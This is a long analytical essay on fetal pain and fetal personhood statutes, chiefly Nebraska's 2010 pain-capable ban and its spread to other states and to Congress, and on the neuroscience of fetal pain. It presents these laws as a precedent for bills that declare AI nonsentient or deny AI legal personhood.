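# Fetal Pain and Fetal Personhood Laws as Precedents for Legislating Sentience

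## Sentience, personhood and what a legislature can declare

Since the 1980s, American legislatures have written disputed claims about fetal pain and fetal personhood into law. Since 2022, several have also considered bills that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, and some of those bills add that AI is not sentient. In both cases, legislatures decide what the law will treat as true while scientists and philosophers still disagree. The abortion record is about four decades older, so it is a natural precedent, in the political sense of a model to learn from rather than a binding court ruling.

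In 2010 Nebraska's legislators banned most abortions from twenty weeks after fertilization and listed their reasons in the statute. The list, as it stands in the Nebraska Legislature's *2019 Nebraska Revised Statutes* (2019), begins with "substantial evidence that an unborn child has the physical structures necessary to experience pain". In the 2025–2026 session an Ohio state representative named Claggett introduced the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, under which AI systems would be "declared to be nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". Both measures take a position on a disputed mind, Nebraska's in favor and the Ohio bill's against, but only Nebraska's makes a claim about evidence. The Ohio bill offers no evidence and does not define sentience, although it defines "AI", "developer" and even "emergent properties".

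### Sentience, pain and nociception

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls these "valenced experiences" (quoted in Tague's 2024 review of Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience*). Birch told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a being needs neither language nor rationality to deserve moral concern, so long as something can feel bad or good to it. Sentience is therefore different from intelligence. It also differs from consciousness and self-awareness, which the Ohio bill denies to AI along with sentience, because a being might in principle see colours and hear sounds without any of them feeling good or bad.

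Most pain researchers use the definition of the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), which revised it in 2020. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either accompanies real or threatened tissue injury or resembles one that does. The 1979 version had included pain "described in terms of" damage, which seemed to require speech, and the task force dropped that phrase so as not to exclude newborns, people with severe disabilities and most animals. Applied to a fetus, the notes attached to the definition mean that being unable to communicate does not rule out pain, but activity in sensory neurons alone does not establish it.

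While the task force was at work, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues wrote to it that the old definition confused what pain is with how to tell whether someone is in pain. Legislators who write about fetal pain are prone to the same mistake, because nearly all the evidence they can cite is of nociception, the nervous system's detection of and response to harmful stimuli, which can occur without any felt pain.

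*Nociception versus Pain*, an explainer from the University of California, San Francisco, distinguishes pain from nociception, the nervous system's response to a harmful stimulus. In nociception, thin nerve fibres carry a signal to the spinal cord, which relays it to the motor neurons that pull the limb away and to the nerves that raise heart rate and blood pressure. This circuit sits mainly in the spinal cord and can work without the brain. Pain occurs when the signal reaches a working brain and produces an unpleasant experience. A patient under general anesthesia whose heart speeds up at the surgeon's cut shows nociception without pain. Some stroke patients feel pain even though no harmful stimulus is present.

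People who have died by neurological criteria are a starker example of reflexes without feeling. According to the *Guidelines for the assessment and acceptance of potential brain-dead organ donors*, some reports found reflex movements in more than 75% of brain-dead people, including finger jerks, abdominal contractions and, in some, flexing of the arms and trunk. These movements come from the spinal cord. *Brain death criterion and organ donation* also describes rises in heart rate and blood pressure when surgeons cut into a donor, which onlookers may misread as a sign of feeling. It is unclear how common these rises are, since *Anesthetic Management of Brain-Dead Donors During Organ Retrieval*, an analysis of 85 cases, found no marked response to surgery. But the argument depends only on whether such responses can occur with no one there to feel them.

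The evidence from stress hormones is harder to dismiss, because the best experiments were well designed. *Fetal Pain* (Dominsky and Solt, 2026), a review by two Israeli obstetricians, describes work from the 1990s in which a London group put needles into fetuses either at a vein inside the fetal liver, which has nerves, or at the point where the cord joins the placenta, which has none. Cortisol, noradrenaline and beta-endorphin rose within minutes at the site with nerves but not at the other. Giving the fetus the opioid fentanyl beforehand blunted the response. These results rule out the possibility that the hormones merely reflect the disturbance of the procedure. They show that the fetus detects the needle and reacts to it, but Dominsky and Solt conclude no more than that, because a hormonal reaction can run through pathways that involve no awareness.

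Nebraska's findings rely on both kinds of sign, citing fetuses that "seek to evade certain stimuli" and hormonal responses that pain medication reduced. Even the opening finding concerns only the physical structures necessary for pain, which aren't sufficient for it, since an anesthetised patient has all of them and feels nothing.

*The fetal pain paradox* replies that clinicians already use validated scales to judge pain in infants born before 28 weeks by their facial expressions, limb movements and breathing, and that the same signs appear in the fetus. It argues that doctors who trust these signs in infants should also trust them in the fetus. This is a good reason to treat both consistently, but it does not measure what either one feels. Dominsky and Solt therefore separate the question of whether to give a fetus pain relief from the question of whether it is in conscious pain.

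### Legal persons

A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Human beings are natural persons, and other entities with this standing, such as corporations, are juridical persons. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and sue, but it has no nervous system, and nobody supposes that it suffers. Lawmakers gave corporations this standing because it is useful, without considering whether corporations could feel.

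The law can also protect sentient beings without making them persons. Cattle are sentient on almost any account, and the law protects them from some kinds of pain. Nebraska's drafters knew this. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1103* (2010), the pain law as first introduced, relied partly on an analogy with rules on laboratory animals, livestock slaughter and hunting, and claimed a state interest in preventing pain in "sentient and nonsentient creatures". On Birch's definition a nonsentient creature cannot feel pain, so the drafters were using the word loosely. A committee later cut the passage.

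A clause on sentience therefore has a different function from a clause on personhood, even when both appear in the same bill, as in Ohio's. A legislature could accept that AI feels nothing and still make some AI systems juridical persons for commercial convenience, as it does with companies. It could also decide that an AI system is sentient and protect it without making it a person, as it does with cattle. Similarly, in abortion law, a finding that a fetus can feel pain at some stage does not make it a person, and a measure that defines embryos as persons from fertilization does not depend on whether they feel pain.

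### What a statute can do with a contested claim

Lawmakers have four main ways to use a claim about sentience or personhood. They can state it as a finding, build it into a definition, require someone to tell it to others, or base a prohibition on it. A single law often combines several of these.

A legislative finding is a statement, usually of fact, that a legislature writes into a law to justify it. It imposes no duties and is written mainly for judges who may have to decide whether the legislature had good reason to act. The wording can change considerably before a bill passes. The Nebraska bill as introduced stated without qualification that the fetus has the structures needed for pain, and the phrase "substantial evidence" was added later. Some findings are not statements of fact. The last of Nebraska's five findings states a purpose, to assert a "compelling state interest" in protecting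 fetuses that can feel pain. Another Nebraska abortion statute uses the words "finds and declares" to introduce a statement that members of the Legislature "expressly deplore" the destruction of unborn human lives.

Definitions attract less notice than findings and often have more legal effect. In the 2010 act, the Nebraska Legislature defined "unborn child" to cover the human organism from fertilization until live birth, so each later use of the term includes a day-old embryo. The Ohio bill defines "person" to exclude AI systems. Experiments cannot refute a definition, so an opponent can only object that the word fits badly or that the consequences are bad. Ohio's nonsentience clause is closer to a definition than to a finding, because it would fix how state law treats AI "for all purposes", apparently regardless of expert testimony. But "nonsentient" also has an ordinary factual meaning,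 so a reader could easily mistake the clause for a report of what science has established.

A fetal pain disclosure law requires clinicians to tell abortion patients about possible fetal pain, or to offer anesthesia for it. Patients hear the claim on a doctor's authority while they are making a decision, so they may act on it even if it is wrong. An error in a legislative finding, by contrast, may do no harm for years. Claggett's bill has no comparable disclosure rule and would not require companies to tell customers that a chatbot feels nothing.

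The Nebraska Legislature also barred abortion from twenty weeks after fertilization, except to avert the woman's death or serious and irreversible physical harm, or to preserve the life of an unborn child. Fetal pain is the stated reason for the ban, but the ban depends on the time since fertilization. It would still apply if a drug reliably anesthetized the fetus, or if a study found that pain begins at thirty weeks. The Ohio bill's prohibitions likewise would not depend on its claim about minds. A marriage to an AI system would be void, as would an AI system's appointment as a company director, even if someone proved that the system could suffer.

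### Counting the weeks

Doctors usually date a pregnancy from the first day of the last menstrual period, which gives the gestational age. Fertilization happens about two weeks later, so a post-fertilization age of 20 weeks is a gestational age of about 22 weeks.

Nebraska's bill originally used the term "gestational age" but defined it as age counted from fertilization, contrary to ordinary medical usage. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2010) records a change to "post-fertilization age" throughout the text. Descriptions of the new law were still confusing. The Diocese of Lincoln described it as a ban after "20 weeks of gestation" and, in the next paragraph, tied the cutoff to pain at 20 weeks after fertilization. JURIST's *Nebraska passes law banning abortions after 20 weeks* (2010), a legal news report, gave the figure with no starting point and compared it with the state's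 previous limit of approximately 24 weeks, which was based on the ability to live outside the womb. A reader would conclude that the limit had moved by four weeks. If the 24 weeks was a gestational figure, as figures for viability usually are, the limit had moved by only about two, because 20 weeks after fertilization is about 22 weeks of gestation.

Comparisons with the medical literature go wrong in the same way, because most of that literature uses gestational age. The table gives a few landmarks in both gestational and post-fertilization age, using a two-week difference to convert between them.

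| Landmark | Weeks of gestation | Weeks after fertilization |
|---|---|---|
| Hormonal responses to needling documented (Dominsky and Solt) | 18–20 | 16–18 |
| Nebraska's 2010 limit | 22 | 20 |
| Nerve fibres from the thalamus, the brain's relay station, begin to enter the cortical plate, the forerunner of the cortex (Dominsky and Solt) | 23–24 | 21–22 |
| Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists considers pain unlikely before this point (Dominsky and Solt) | 28 | 26 |

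Nebraska's statute counts weeks from fertilization, while the review counts from the last menstrual period, which is about two weeks earlier. The ban at 20 weeks therefore begins one or two weeks before the fibres arrive at 23 to 24 weeks, not three or four. The hormone evidence seems to coincide with the statutory line but falls two to four weeks before it. Advocates also mix the two counts. Americans United for Life (2023), an anti-abortion legal group, put pain at "12 weeks' gestation" in a heading and at 20 weeks after fertilization in the text below it, which are ten weeks apart, not eight. A state that copied Nebraska's number but counted from the last menstrual period would ban abortion two weeks sooner.

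### The constitutional frame

The two weeks mattered in court because states could not then ban abortion before viability, the stage at which a fetus could survive outside the womb. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a woman's choice to end a pregnancy before that stage. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) kept this limit on bans but let states regulate abortion earlier in pregnancy if they placed no "undue burden" on the choice. Nebraska's limit, at about 22 weeks of gestation, fell short of the 24 or so that its older law had used for viability. This explains why its legislators called their interest in fetal pain "compelling", the term *Roe* had used for an interest strong enough to justify a ban. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) overruled both decisions and returned the question to elected legislatures, and the majority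 accepted preventing fetal pain as a legitimate interest. States no longer needed a claim about pain to ban abortion before viability. Nebraska's general limit is now 12 weeks of pregnancy, according to FindLaw, about ten weeks earlier than the point at which its legislators had found substantial evidence of a capacity for pain.

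## The texts of the fetal pain laws

Congress put fetal pain into a federal statute seven years before Nebraska's act. The statute was the 2003 ban on "partial-birth" abortion, a late method in which the doctor partly delivers the fetus first. In one of its many findings, reproduced in Cohen and Sayeed's *Fetal Pain, Abortion, Viability and the Constitution* (2011), Congress called it "a medical fact" that a fetus at that stage can feel pain, and added that it feels pain more intensely than a newborn does. Congress banned only that method, but state legislators soon used the claim more broadly. Some required doctors to tell patients about fetal pain, Utah's required doctors to give drugs for it, and Nebraska's cited it to ban nearly all abortions after a certain week.

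### Disclosure and anesthesia

Minnesota, Arkansas and Georgia all passed fetal pain disclosure laws in 2005. Minnesota required doctors to tell patients who were at least 20 weeks pregnant, counting from the last menstrual period, whether an anesthetic or painkiller would relieve pain in the fetus and what risks the drug carried for the patient. Arkansas and Georgia also dictated wording for printed material, which had to state that by 20 weeks of gestation a fetus has the physical structures needed to feel pain, that it tries to avoid certain stimuli in a way that would look like pain in an infant, and that surgeons routinely give anesthesia to fetuses of that age.

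Nebraska's legislators later used these statements, in the same order, as the opening findings of their ban, but changed 20 weeks of gestation to 20 weeks after fertilization. The two states therefore used the same evidence for claims about fetuses of different ages, 18 weeks after fertilization in Georgia and 20 weeks in Nebraska.

The federal Unborn Child Pain Awareness bill would have required abortion providers to tell any woman 20 weeks or more past fertilization that the procedure would cause the fetus pain, and to offer her anesthesia for the fetus. On December 6, 2006, the House voted 250 to 162 in favor, but the bill fell 25 votes short because House leaders had brought it up under a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of the votes cast. States continued to act on their own, and by August 2014 twelve of them required written counseling material that discussed fetal pain.

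In 2016, Utah became the first state to require doctors performing an abortion at 20 weeks of gestation or later to give a drug that would eliminate or ease the fetus's pain. Of the laws in this section, Utah's follows most directly from the claim that a fetus can feel pain. The drug spares the fetus some pain if it can feel the procedure, but otherwise the patient takes on whatever risk the drug carries with no benefit to the fetus. The law has mattered less since the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, because Utah's general limit then dropped to 18 weeks and the anesthesia rule now applies only to abortions allowed under exceptions to that limit.

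### Nebraska's act, clause by clause

Mike Flood, the speaker of Nebraska's legislature, introduced the first pain-capable ban, a law prohibiting most abortions from a stage at which legislators say a fetus can feel pain. The legislature's Judiciary Committee approved an amended version 5 to 3. The full legislature passed the bill 44 to 5, according to JURIST, and Governor Dave Heineman signed it on April 13, 2010.

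Flood's bill began as the Abortion Pain Prevention Act, and two of its findings were about abortion itself. One claimed there was substantial evidence that the methods used from 20 weeks onward would cause the fetus substantial pain. The other claimed that expert testimony "confirms" a fetus can feel such pain even when the woman is under general anesthesia. The committee struck both, along with the comparison to laboratory animals and livestock, and renamed the bill the Pain-Capable Unborn Child Protection Act. The five findings that became law, in the Nebraska Revised Statutes' *Legislative findings* (2019), cover anatomy, avoidance of stimuli, anesthesia in prenatal surgery, stress hormones and the state's purpose, but none states that abortion causes pain.

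The new title moved the emphasis from preventing an experience to protecting a class of fetuses. Cohen and Sayeed, a law professor and a neonatologist at Harvard, explain why this could matter in court. One argument for the ban is that preventing pain is by itself a strong enough reason to prohibit abortion. They object that the same reasoning would let a state outlaw hunting, painful animal experiments and any slaughter that isn't painless. The second argument, which they think is better, adds the prevention of pain to the state's interest in fetal life. That interest was not yet "compelling" before viability, but the two together might be.

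They still reject it, partly because doctors could give the fetus a painkiller. If pain is what makes the state's interest compelling, then removing the pain should remove most of the interest, and a ban that covers painless abortions is too broad. Nebraska's own findings support this objection, since one records that medication reduced the fetus's hormonal response. A defender of the act could answer that the *capacity* for pain is what earns protection, whether or not the fetus feels anything during the procedure. That fits the new title well, but it raises the comparison with animals again, because a cow also has the capacity for pain. The defender would need a reason why the capacity counts for more in a human fetus, and the act does not contain one.

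The phrase "substantial medical evidence" appears once, in the finding on the state's purpose, which is to protect fetuses once such evidence "indicates that they are capable of feeling pain". No other part of the findings mentions a capacity to feel pain, and this subordinate clause gives no number of weeks. The 20-week figure comes from the finding on anatomy, so a reader has to combine the two findings to get the claim that a fetus can feel pain at 20 weeks.

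The wording also sets a low bar, because there can be substantial evidence for a claim even when there is better evidence against it. Legislators needed only enough support to give a court a reason to defer, and did not have to say that most experts agreed with them.

The phrase mattered legally mainly because it gave the state an interest separate from viability. *See You in Court* (Venzor, 2011), a Nebraska law student's analysis of the bill, quotes the law professor Teresa Stanton Collett, who testified for it. She pointed out that the Supreme Court had never called viability the exclusive standard and had never considered fetal pain. Even Senator Danielle Conrad, who voted against the bill, conceded that the question was new.

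A separate interest also offered a way around *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979). The Court had ruled that the attending physician must judge viability in each case, and that legislators could not declare a number of weeks, or any other single factor, to be the point at which the state's interest in the fetus becomes compelling. Collett argued that the ruling did not apply because Nebraska was drawing its line at pain, not viability. Opponents replied that 20 weeks was still a fixed number, which was a fair point given the wording of *Franklin*, though the Court was considering only viability there.

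**The definition of age.** The act counts age from "the fusion of a human spermatozoon with a human ovum", according to the Nebraska Revised Statutes' *Terms, defined* (2016). Doctors can rarely observe that event. Cohen and Sayeed call the choice "curious and at odds with clinical practice", since doctors can only assume that conception came 11 to 21 days after the last menstrual period began. In practice, doctors took an age from ultrasound and subtracted two weeks in nearly all of the 2,698 abortions in 2025 covered by the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Abortion Dashboard*.

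The definition misled even careful readers. Flood told the committee that the Supreme Court had placed viability at 23 to 24 weeks of gestation, perhaps earlier. The ban began 20 weeks after fertilization, which is 22 weeks of gestation, so it would apply one to two weeks before viability. Venzor concluded that the gap was three to four weeks, the result of subtracting 20 from 23 or 24 without converting both to weeks of gestation.

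*Abortion; performance; restrictions* (2019), in the Nebraska Revised Statutes, requires a doctor to determine the probable age of the fetus before any abortion, except in an emergency. It forbids the abortion if that age is 20 weeks or more, subject to the exceptions. The section does not mention pain.

The exceptions for the woman's life and physical health do not cover the risk that she will harm herself. The committee added an exception for saving the life of another fetus after hearing about a woman whose twins had a dangerous imbalance in their shared blood supply, and who had ended one twin's life at 22 weeks to save the other. There is no exception for rape, incest or a fatal fetal abnormality.

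When an exception applies, the doctor must choose the method that gives the fetus the best chance of survival, unless that method poses a greater risk of death or grave physical harm to the woman. The act does not require pain relief for the fetus in these cases. This omission would be strange if legislators had been concerned mainly with pain, because these are the abortions they knew would still happen after 20 weeks. More likely, they used pain to justify protecting fetal life.

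Cohen and Sayeed illustrate this with two imaginary patients at an Omaha clinic, both almost 23 weeks pregnant by the clinical count. The clinic turns both away. One goes home, and the other goes into labor from the shock and delivers within the hour. She chooses comfort care for the newborn, and her doctors respect the choice, because American pediatricians generally agreed at the time that infants born so early should not be resuscitated. The act has no provisions on pain relief or treatment for that infant.

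Under the Nebraska Revised Statutes' *Prohibited abortion; penalty* (2019), a doctor who intentionally or recklessly breaks the ban commits a Class IV felony, and the woman faces no penalty. In 2010 a Class IV felony carried up to five years in prison, a fine of $10,000 or both, according to Catholic Exchange, a religious news site. The woman or the father may also sue for damages. Cohen and Sayeed list grandparents as well, but the committee had removed them from the bill. A bill in the Nebraska Legislature, *LB1109* (2024), proposed repealing the felony section.

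The drafters expected to be sued and included a severability clause. Under the Nebraska Revised Statutes' *Severability* (2019), if a court strikes down any part of the act, the rest remains in force. Legislators also declared that they would have passed each phrase even if others were struck down.

So the scientific claim sits entirely in the title and the findings, and the clauses that bind anyone depend on a count of weeks.

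### How the text spread

The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, keeps the most detailed list of these laws. Its *Legislative and Litigation Overview of 20-Week Abortion Laws* (2021) counts 23 states that passed a 20-week ban between January 2010 and September 2021, and reports that all but one of the laws refer to fetal pain in a title, a finding or a statement of purpose.

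An independent count broadly supports the total. In August 2014, a tally based on the tracker of the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, had nine states with pain-based bans, while Lozier's list has 13 for that date. The four extra states are Arizona, Georgia, Idaho and Mississippi. Courts had intervened against the first three states' laws, and Mississippi's was a month old. The lists seem to differ in whether they count laws not fully in force, rather than in which laws they show as passed.

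The "all but one" claim is less secure. The Charlotte Lozier Institute's own entries show no pain language in the title, findings or purpose of two laws, Iowa's and Ohio's. The discrepancy arises because an earlier edition, *Legislative and Litigation Overview of Five-Month Abortion Laws*, also counted definitions. Ohio's legislators defined a "pain-capable unborn child" as one of 20 weeks or more after fertilization, which made the capacity for pain a matter of definition. Iowa's legislators dropped the findings that an earlier version of their bill had contained, although Representative Shannon Lundgren, who managed the bill on the House floor, still gave fetal pain as the reason for it.

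Laws in other states tended to include more findings than Nebraska's, which had five. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and South Carolina each had 11, with detail on the development of the nervous system. Some states also disputed the view that pain requires a cortex, citing children born without most of theirs. South Dakota had only two findings, one of which claims "substantial medical evidence" of a capacity for pain by 20 weeks after fertilization, a more direct statement than any in Nebraska's findings. North Dakota had a statement of purpose but no findings.

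The statement of purpose varied least from state to state, and at least ten states used Nebraska's almost word for word. Wisconsin's legislators added in 2015 that they were asserting a "separate and independent" interest that begins when the fetus can feel pain, and were not asking the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe*. In Kentucky, Mississippi and Montana, the findings passed with the bill but apparently never reached the published code, so a doctor looking up the law there would find the limit without the reason for it.

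The age varied more from law to law. Seventeen of the 23 laws count from fertilization and six from the last menstrual period. Georgia's law uses the term "gestational age" but defines it as age after fertilization, a confusion that Nebraska's committee had removed from its own bill. Kansas counts by gestation but sets the limit at 22 weeks, equivalent to Nebraska's 20 weeks after fertilization. Arizona's legislators put the capacity for pain at 20 weeks of gestation, two weeks earlier than Nebraska's did, citing what they called "substantial and well-documented medical evidence".

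The 20-week limit predates the fetal pain argument. Delaware adopted it in 1969, North Carolina in 1973 and Utah in 1991, and Lozier found no sign that fetal pain influenced any of these laws.

Most of the pain-capable bans have lost their practical importance since 2022. The table groups Lozier's 23 states by the general limit in force at the end of 2025.

| General limit at the end of 2025 | States with a 20-week law | Number |
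|---|---|---|
| Ban throughout pregnancy, with narrow exceptions | Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, West Virginia | 13 |
| About six weeks | Georgia, Iowa, South Carolina | 3 |
| 12 weeks | Nebraska | 1 |
| The 20-week law, or its equivalent of 22 weeks' gestation | Kansas, Wisconsin | 2 |
| Viability, under a state constitutional amendment | Arizona, Missouri, Montana, Ohio | 4 |

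Stricter bans have superseded 17 of the 23 laws, and voters have overridden four by protecting abortion until viability. Kansas and Wisconsin are the only states where the pain-based limit still determines how late most women can have an abortion.

A 20-week limit can still have some effect after a state adopts an earlier one. The Center for Reproductive Rights, a legal advocacy group, lists both a 12-week and a 20-week limit for Nebraska. The 12-week ban has exceptions for sexual assault and incest, according to the Nebraska Revised Statutes' *Abortion; physician; duties; unlawful acts; exceptions*, while the 2010 act that set the 20-week limit has neither. Together, they let a woman pregnant by rape have an abortion after 12 weeks, but not once the fetus reaches 20 weeks after fertilization. Such cases must be very rare, and the state's figures for 2025 show no abortion at that stage for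 any reason.

### The federal bill

In 2012, Representative Trent Franks of Arizona introduced a pain-capable abortion ban for the District of Columbia. A year later he introduced a national ban, with a limit of 20 weeks after fertilization and up to five years in prison for the doctor. Its findings made a more specific claim than Nebraska's, that by 20 weeks after fertilization at the latest, nerves link pain receptors to the thalamus and the subcortical plate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex.

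| Date | Vote | For–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | House, disclosure bill | 250–162 | Failed, needed two-thirds |
| July 2012 | House, ban for the District of Columbia | 220–154 | Failed, needed two-thirds |
| June 2013 | House, national ban | 228–196 | Passed |
| May 2015 | House, national ban | 242–184 | Passed |
| September 2015 | Senate, motion to end debate | 54–42 | Failed, needed 60 |
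| October 2017 | House, national ban | 237–189 | Passed |
| January 2018 | Senate, motion to end debate | 51–46 | Failed, needed 60 |

The disclosure bill won more House votes than any of the bans did, though in a different Congress. The 2017 ban also had exceptions for adult rape victims who had received counseling or medical treatment, and for minors whose rape or incest had been reported to the authorities. A rationale based on pain doesn't easily explain these exceptions, because the circumstances of conception don't affect a fetus's nervous system. They make more sense as a compromise between protecting fetal life and sparing victims, with pain as the argument for where to set the gestational limit.

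Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina reintroduced the bill in January 2021 with 45 co-sponsors, all Republicans, and it went no further than the Judiciary Committee. In September 2022, three months after *Dobbs*, he introduced a version with a 15-week limit. Its title still included "pain-capable", but the limit was about seven weeks earlier than in his previous bill.

### No date for review

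Legislators who act on disputed science can provide for revisiting the law by adding a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless the legislature renews it, or by asking a health department or expert panel to report on the evidence every few years. Nebraska's act has neither provision. Lozier's surveys mention no sunset clause or scheduled review of the evidence in any of the other 22 laws, but their compilers were not looking for either.

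The Nebraska Code's *Report to Department of Health and Human Services* (2009) requires the health department to publish each year the ages, methods and medical grounds that doctors report. This information shows whether doctors are complying with the law, but it is not evidence about whether a fetus feels pain.

The drafters' statement of purpose refers to "the stage at which substantial medical evidence indicates" a capacity for pain. A ban that began at that stage would have moved earlier or later with the evidence, but someone would have had to decide periodically where the stage was. Doctors would have found the law harder to follow, and a court might have found it too vague to enforce with felony penalties. A fixed number of weeks is clearer, but changing it requires a new vote.

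Legislators who have returned to the question have moved the claimed onset of pain earlier. Tennessee's 2020 findings cite evidence for pain at 11 to 12 weeks of gestation, or even at five and a half weeks. Nebraska's 2010 findings were still in the state's code in January 2024, after its 12-week ban had become law, and legislators amended the act in 2025 only to bring its reporting rules into line with that ban.

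## What physiology shows about fetal pain

For a fetus to feel a needle, a signal has to travel from its skin through its spinal cord to its brain, and the brain has to turn the signal into an unpleasant experience. Anatomists can date the development of most of this pathway to within a few weeks, but nobody can date when the experience becomes possible, because the fetus cannot report it and researchers disagree about which part of the brain produces it. Specialists who accept much the same data have therefore put the earliest possible pain anywhere from about 12 weeks of gestation to a year after birth.

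### The pathway and its dates

The signal starts in nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to strong heat, cold, pressure or corrosive chemicals. A nerve fibre carries it into the spinal cord, where it can set off a reflex. A longer route, the spinothalamic tract, runs up to the thalamus, and further fibres run from there to the cortex. In a fetus, these last fibres stop for some weeks in the subplate, the temporary layer under the developing cortex, before they grow into the cortical plate, which becomes the adult cortex.

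Much of the later debate relies on dates compiled in *Fetal Pain* (Lee, Ralston and colleagues, 2005), a review that a University of California, San Francisco team published in the medical journal *JAMA* while Congress was considering the fetal pain disclosure bill. *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Consult Series #59* (Norton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2022), which gives guidance to American specialists in high-risk pregnancy, has newer dates. The dates in the table are from *Fetal Pain* unless another review is named, and the last column subtracts two weeks from the gestational age.

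| Step | Weeks of gestation | Weeks after fertilization |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory receptors appear in the skin around the mouth | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Spinal reflex in response to harmless touch | 8 | 6 |
| Sensory receptors appear in the skin of the abdomen | 15 | 13 |
| Fibres climb from the spinal cord toward the thalamus (Dominsky and Solt) | from about 15 | from about 13 |
| Neurons for nociception appear in the nerve clusters beside the spinal cord | 19 | 17 |
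| Thalamic fibres reach the subplate, earliest date (Norton and colleagues) | 12–18 | 10–16 |
| Thalamic fibres reach the subplate | 20–22 | 18–20 |
| Thalamic fibres enter the cortical plate | 23–24 | 21–22 |
| Cortex gives a consistent electrical response to a stimulus | 29 | 27 |
| Brain recordings show a pattern of wakefulness | 30 | 28 |

The steps don't fall in strict order, probably because the dates come from separate studies of different fetuses. Reviewers also disagree about when thalamic fibres reach the subplate. Norton and colleagues give 12 to 18 weeks of gestation in one paragraph and 20 to 22 weeks in the next, without explaining the difference. A few fibres may arrive long before the rest. The argument for pain at 12 weeks depends on the earliest of these dates.

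The evidence is thinnest for the most disputed step, the arrival of thalamic fibres in the cortex. Lee and colleagues point out that no one had examined the pain fibres. Researchers had traced other thalamic fibres in small numbers of fetuses, and reviewers assumed that pain fibres develop at a similar time. In a study of eight fetuses, fibres reached the visual cortex at 23 to 27 weeks of gestation, an estimate based on one fetus of 26 weeks. In a study of seven, they reached the auditory cortex at 26 to 28 weeks, though one specimen had a few at 24. Another group examined 12 specimens and found fibres in the prefrontal cortex of a single preterm baby, from which it inferred that they arrive at 28 to 30 weeks. In the region that registers touch, fibres had not arrived by 24 weeks.

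Lee and colleagues give an overall range of 23 to 30 weeks of gestation, or 21 to 28 weeks after fertilization. The range covers several parts of the cortex in a few dozen fetuses, so it does not mark a single moment when the cortex is connected.

Studies of premature babies often use "postconceptional age", which Lee and colleagues define as gestational age at birth plus the weeks since. Despite its name, this age is not counted from conception, so a baby at 30 weeks of postconceptional age is only 28 weeks past fertilization.

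Some legislative claims about fetal pain fail even on the earliest dates. Tennessee's legislators cited evidence of pain at five and a half weeks. The first receptors appear around the mouth at about that time if the legislators were counting from fertilization, and two weeks later if they were counting from the last menstrual period. Either way, the fetus has no route from skin to brain at that stage. Derbyshire, the psychologist who has done most to argue for the possibility of pain from 12 weeks, puts the growth of nociceptors at 8 to 16 weeks of gestation in *What We Can Say About "Fetal Pain"* (2022) and concludes that any argument for pain in the first trimester is in serious difficulty.

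### Reflexes and faces

A fetus starts to move at about 7.5 weeks of gestation, without any stimulus. Fitzgerald (2024), a neuroscientist at University College London, explains in *RCOG update on fetal awareness* that neurons in the spinal cord and brainstem generate these movements. Her talk presented the 2022 review by Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG). In the second trimester, a needle can also make the fetus pull away, the kind of movement that Georgia's and Nebraska's legislators cited.

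Lee and colleagues give good reasons not to read the fetal withdrawal reflex as pain. Babies with anencephaly, who lack functioning brain tissue above the brainstem, pull away from touch, and so do patients in a persistent vegetative state. Healthy newborns also pull away from touch much lighter than would bother an older child.

When a nurse pricks a newborn's heel for a blood test, the baby makes facial movements much like those of an adult in pain. Lee and colleagues found reports of these movements at 28 to 30 weeks of postconceptional age but not at 25 to 27. The movements may not require the cortex. One study of babies at around 32 weeks found the same grimaces in those with serious damage to the cortex as in those without. Norton and colleagues add that the circuits that move the face arise from the brainstem, not the cortex.

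A better test compares a harmful stimulus with a harmless one. Fitzgerald describes a study of infants at less than 28 weeks in which a heel prick produced no specific change in movement and a diaper change had more effect. Between 28 and 36 weeks, a prick and a light touch set off the same muscle reflex, and the responses differed only at term. Facial expressions in response to a prick and a touch began to differ at about 33 weeks of gestation. Fitzgerald concludes that a second-trimester fetus reacts to being touched, not to pain.

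These results seriously weaken the case for treating a flinch as a sign of pain, since a touch produces the same flinch. They are weaker evidence that pain is absent, because a very immature baby might find the prick unpleasant but have no distinctive movement to show it, or might find the diaper change unpleasant too.

Researchers have also scored fetuses' facial expressions. Dominsky and Solt describe the Fetal-7 scale, which uses three-dimensional ultrasound to record fetuses, mostly in the third trimester, as doctors inject them with anesthetic before surgery. Fitzgerald objects to earlier work by the scale's lead researcher because it included no harmless stimulus for comparison and because fetuses make the same grimaces spontaneously.

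### Stress hormones and blood flow

The London needling experiments are better controlled because they compared a site with nerves to one without. The same group also found that blood flow to the fetal brain increased only when the needle entered the site with nerves, from as early as 16 weeks of gestation.

But the contrast between the two sites is less clear-cut than Dominsky and Solt suggest. Lee and colleagues cite findings that noradrenaline can rise after a transfusion through the cord, which has no nerves to detect the needle, and that beta-endorphin can rise after repeated blood sampling there. Blood flow to the brain also increases when a fetus is short of oxygen. In adults, exercise raises cortisol and beta-endorphin without harming the body.

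The experiment with painkillers has similar limits. Twenty-eight fetuses received fentanyl before a transfusion through the vein inside the liver. Their beta-endorphin levels and blood flow changed less than those of untreated fetuses, but their cortisol response was not significantly smaller. Even if every response had disappeared, the result would not have shown that the fetuses felt pain, because opioids act on the spinal cord and brainstem as well as the cortex. In adults who can describe what they feel, the hormonal stress response to surgery can continue after doctors have controlled the pain.

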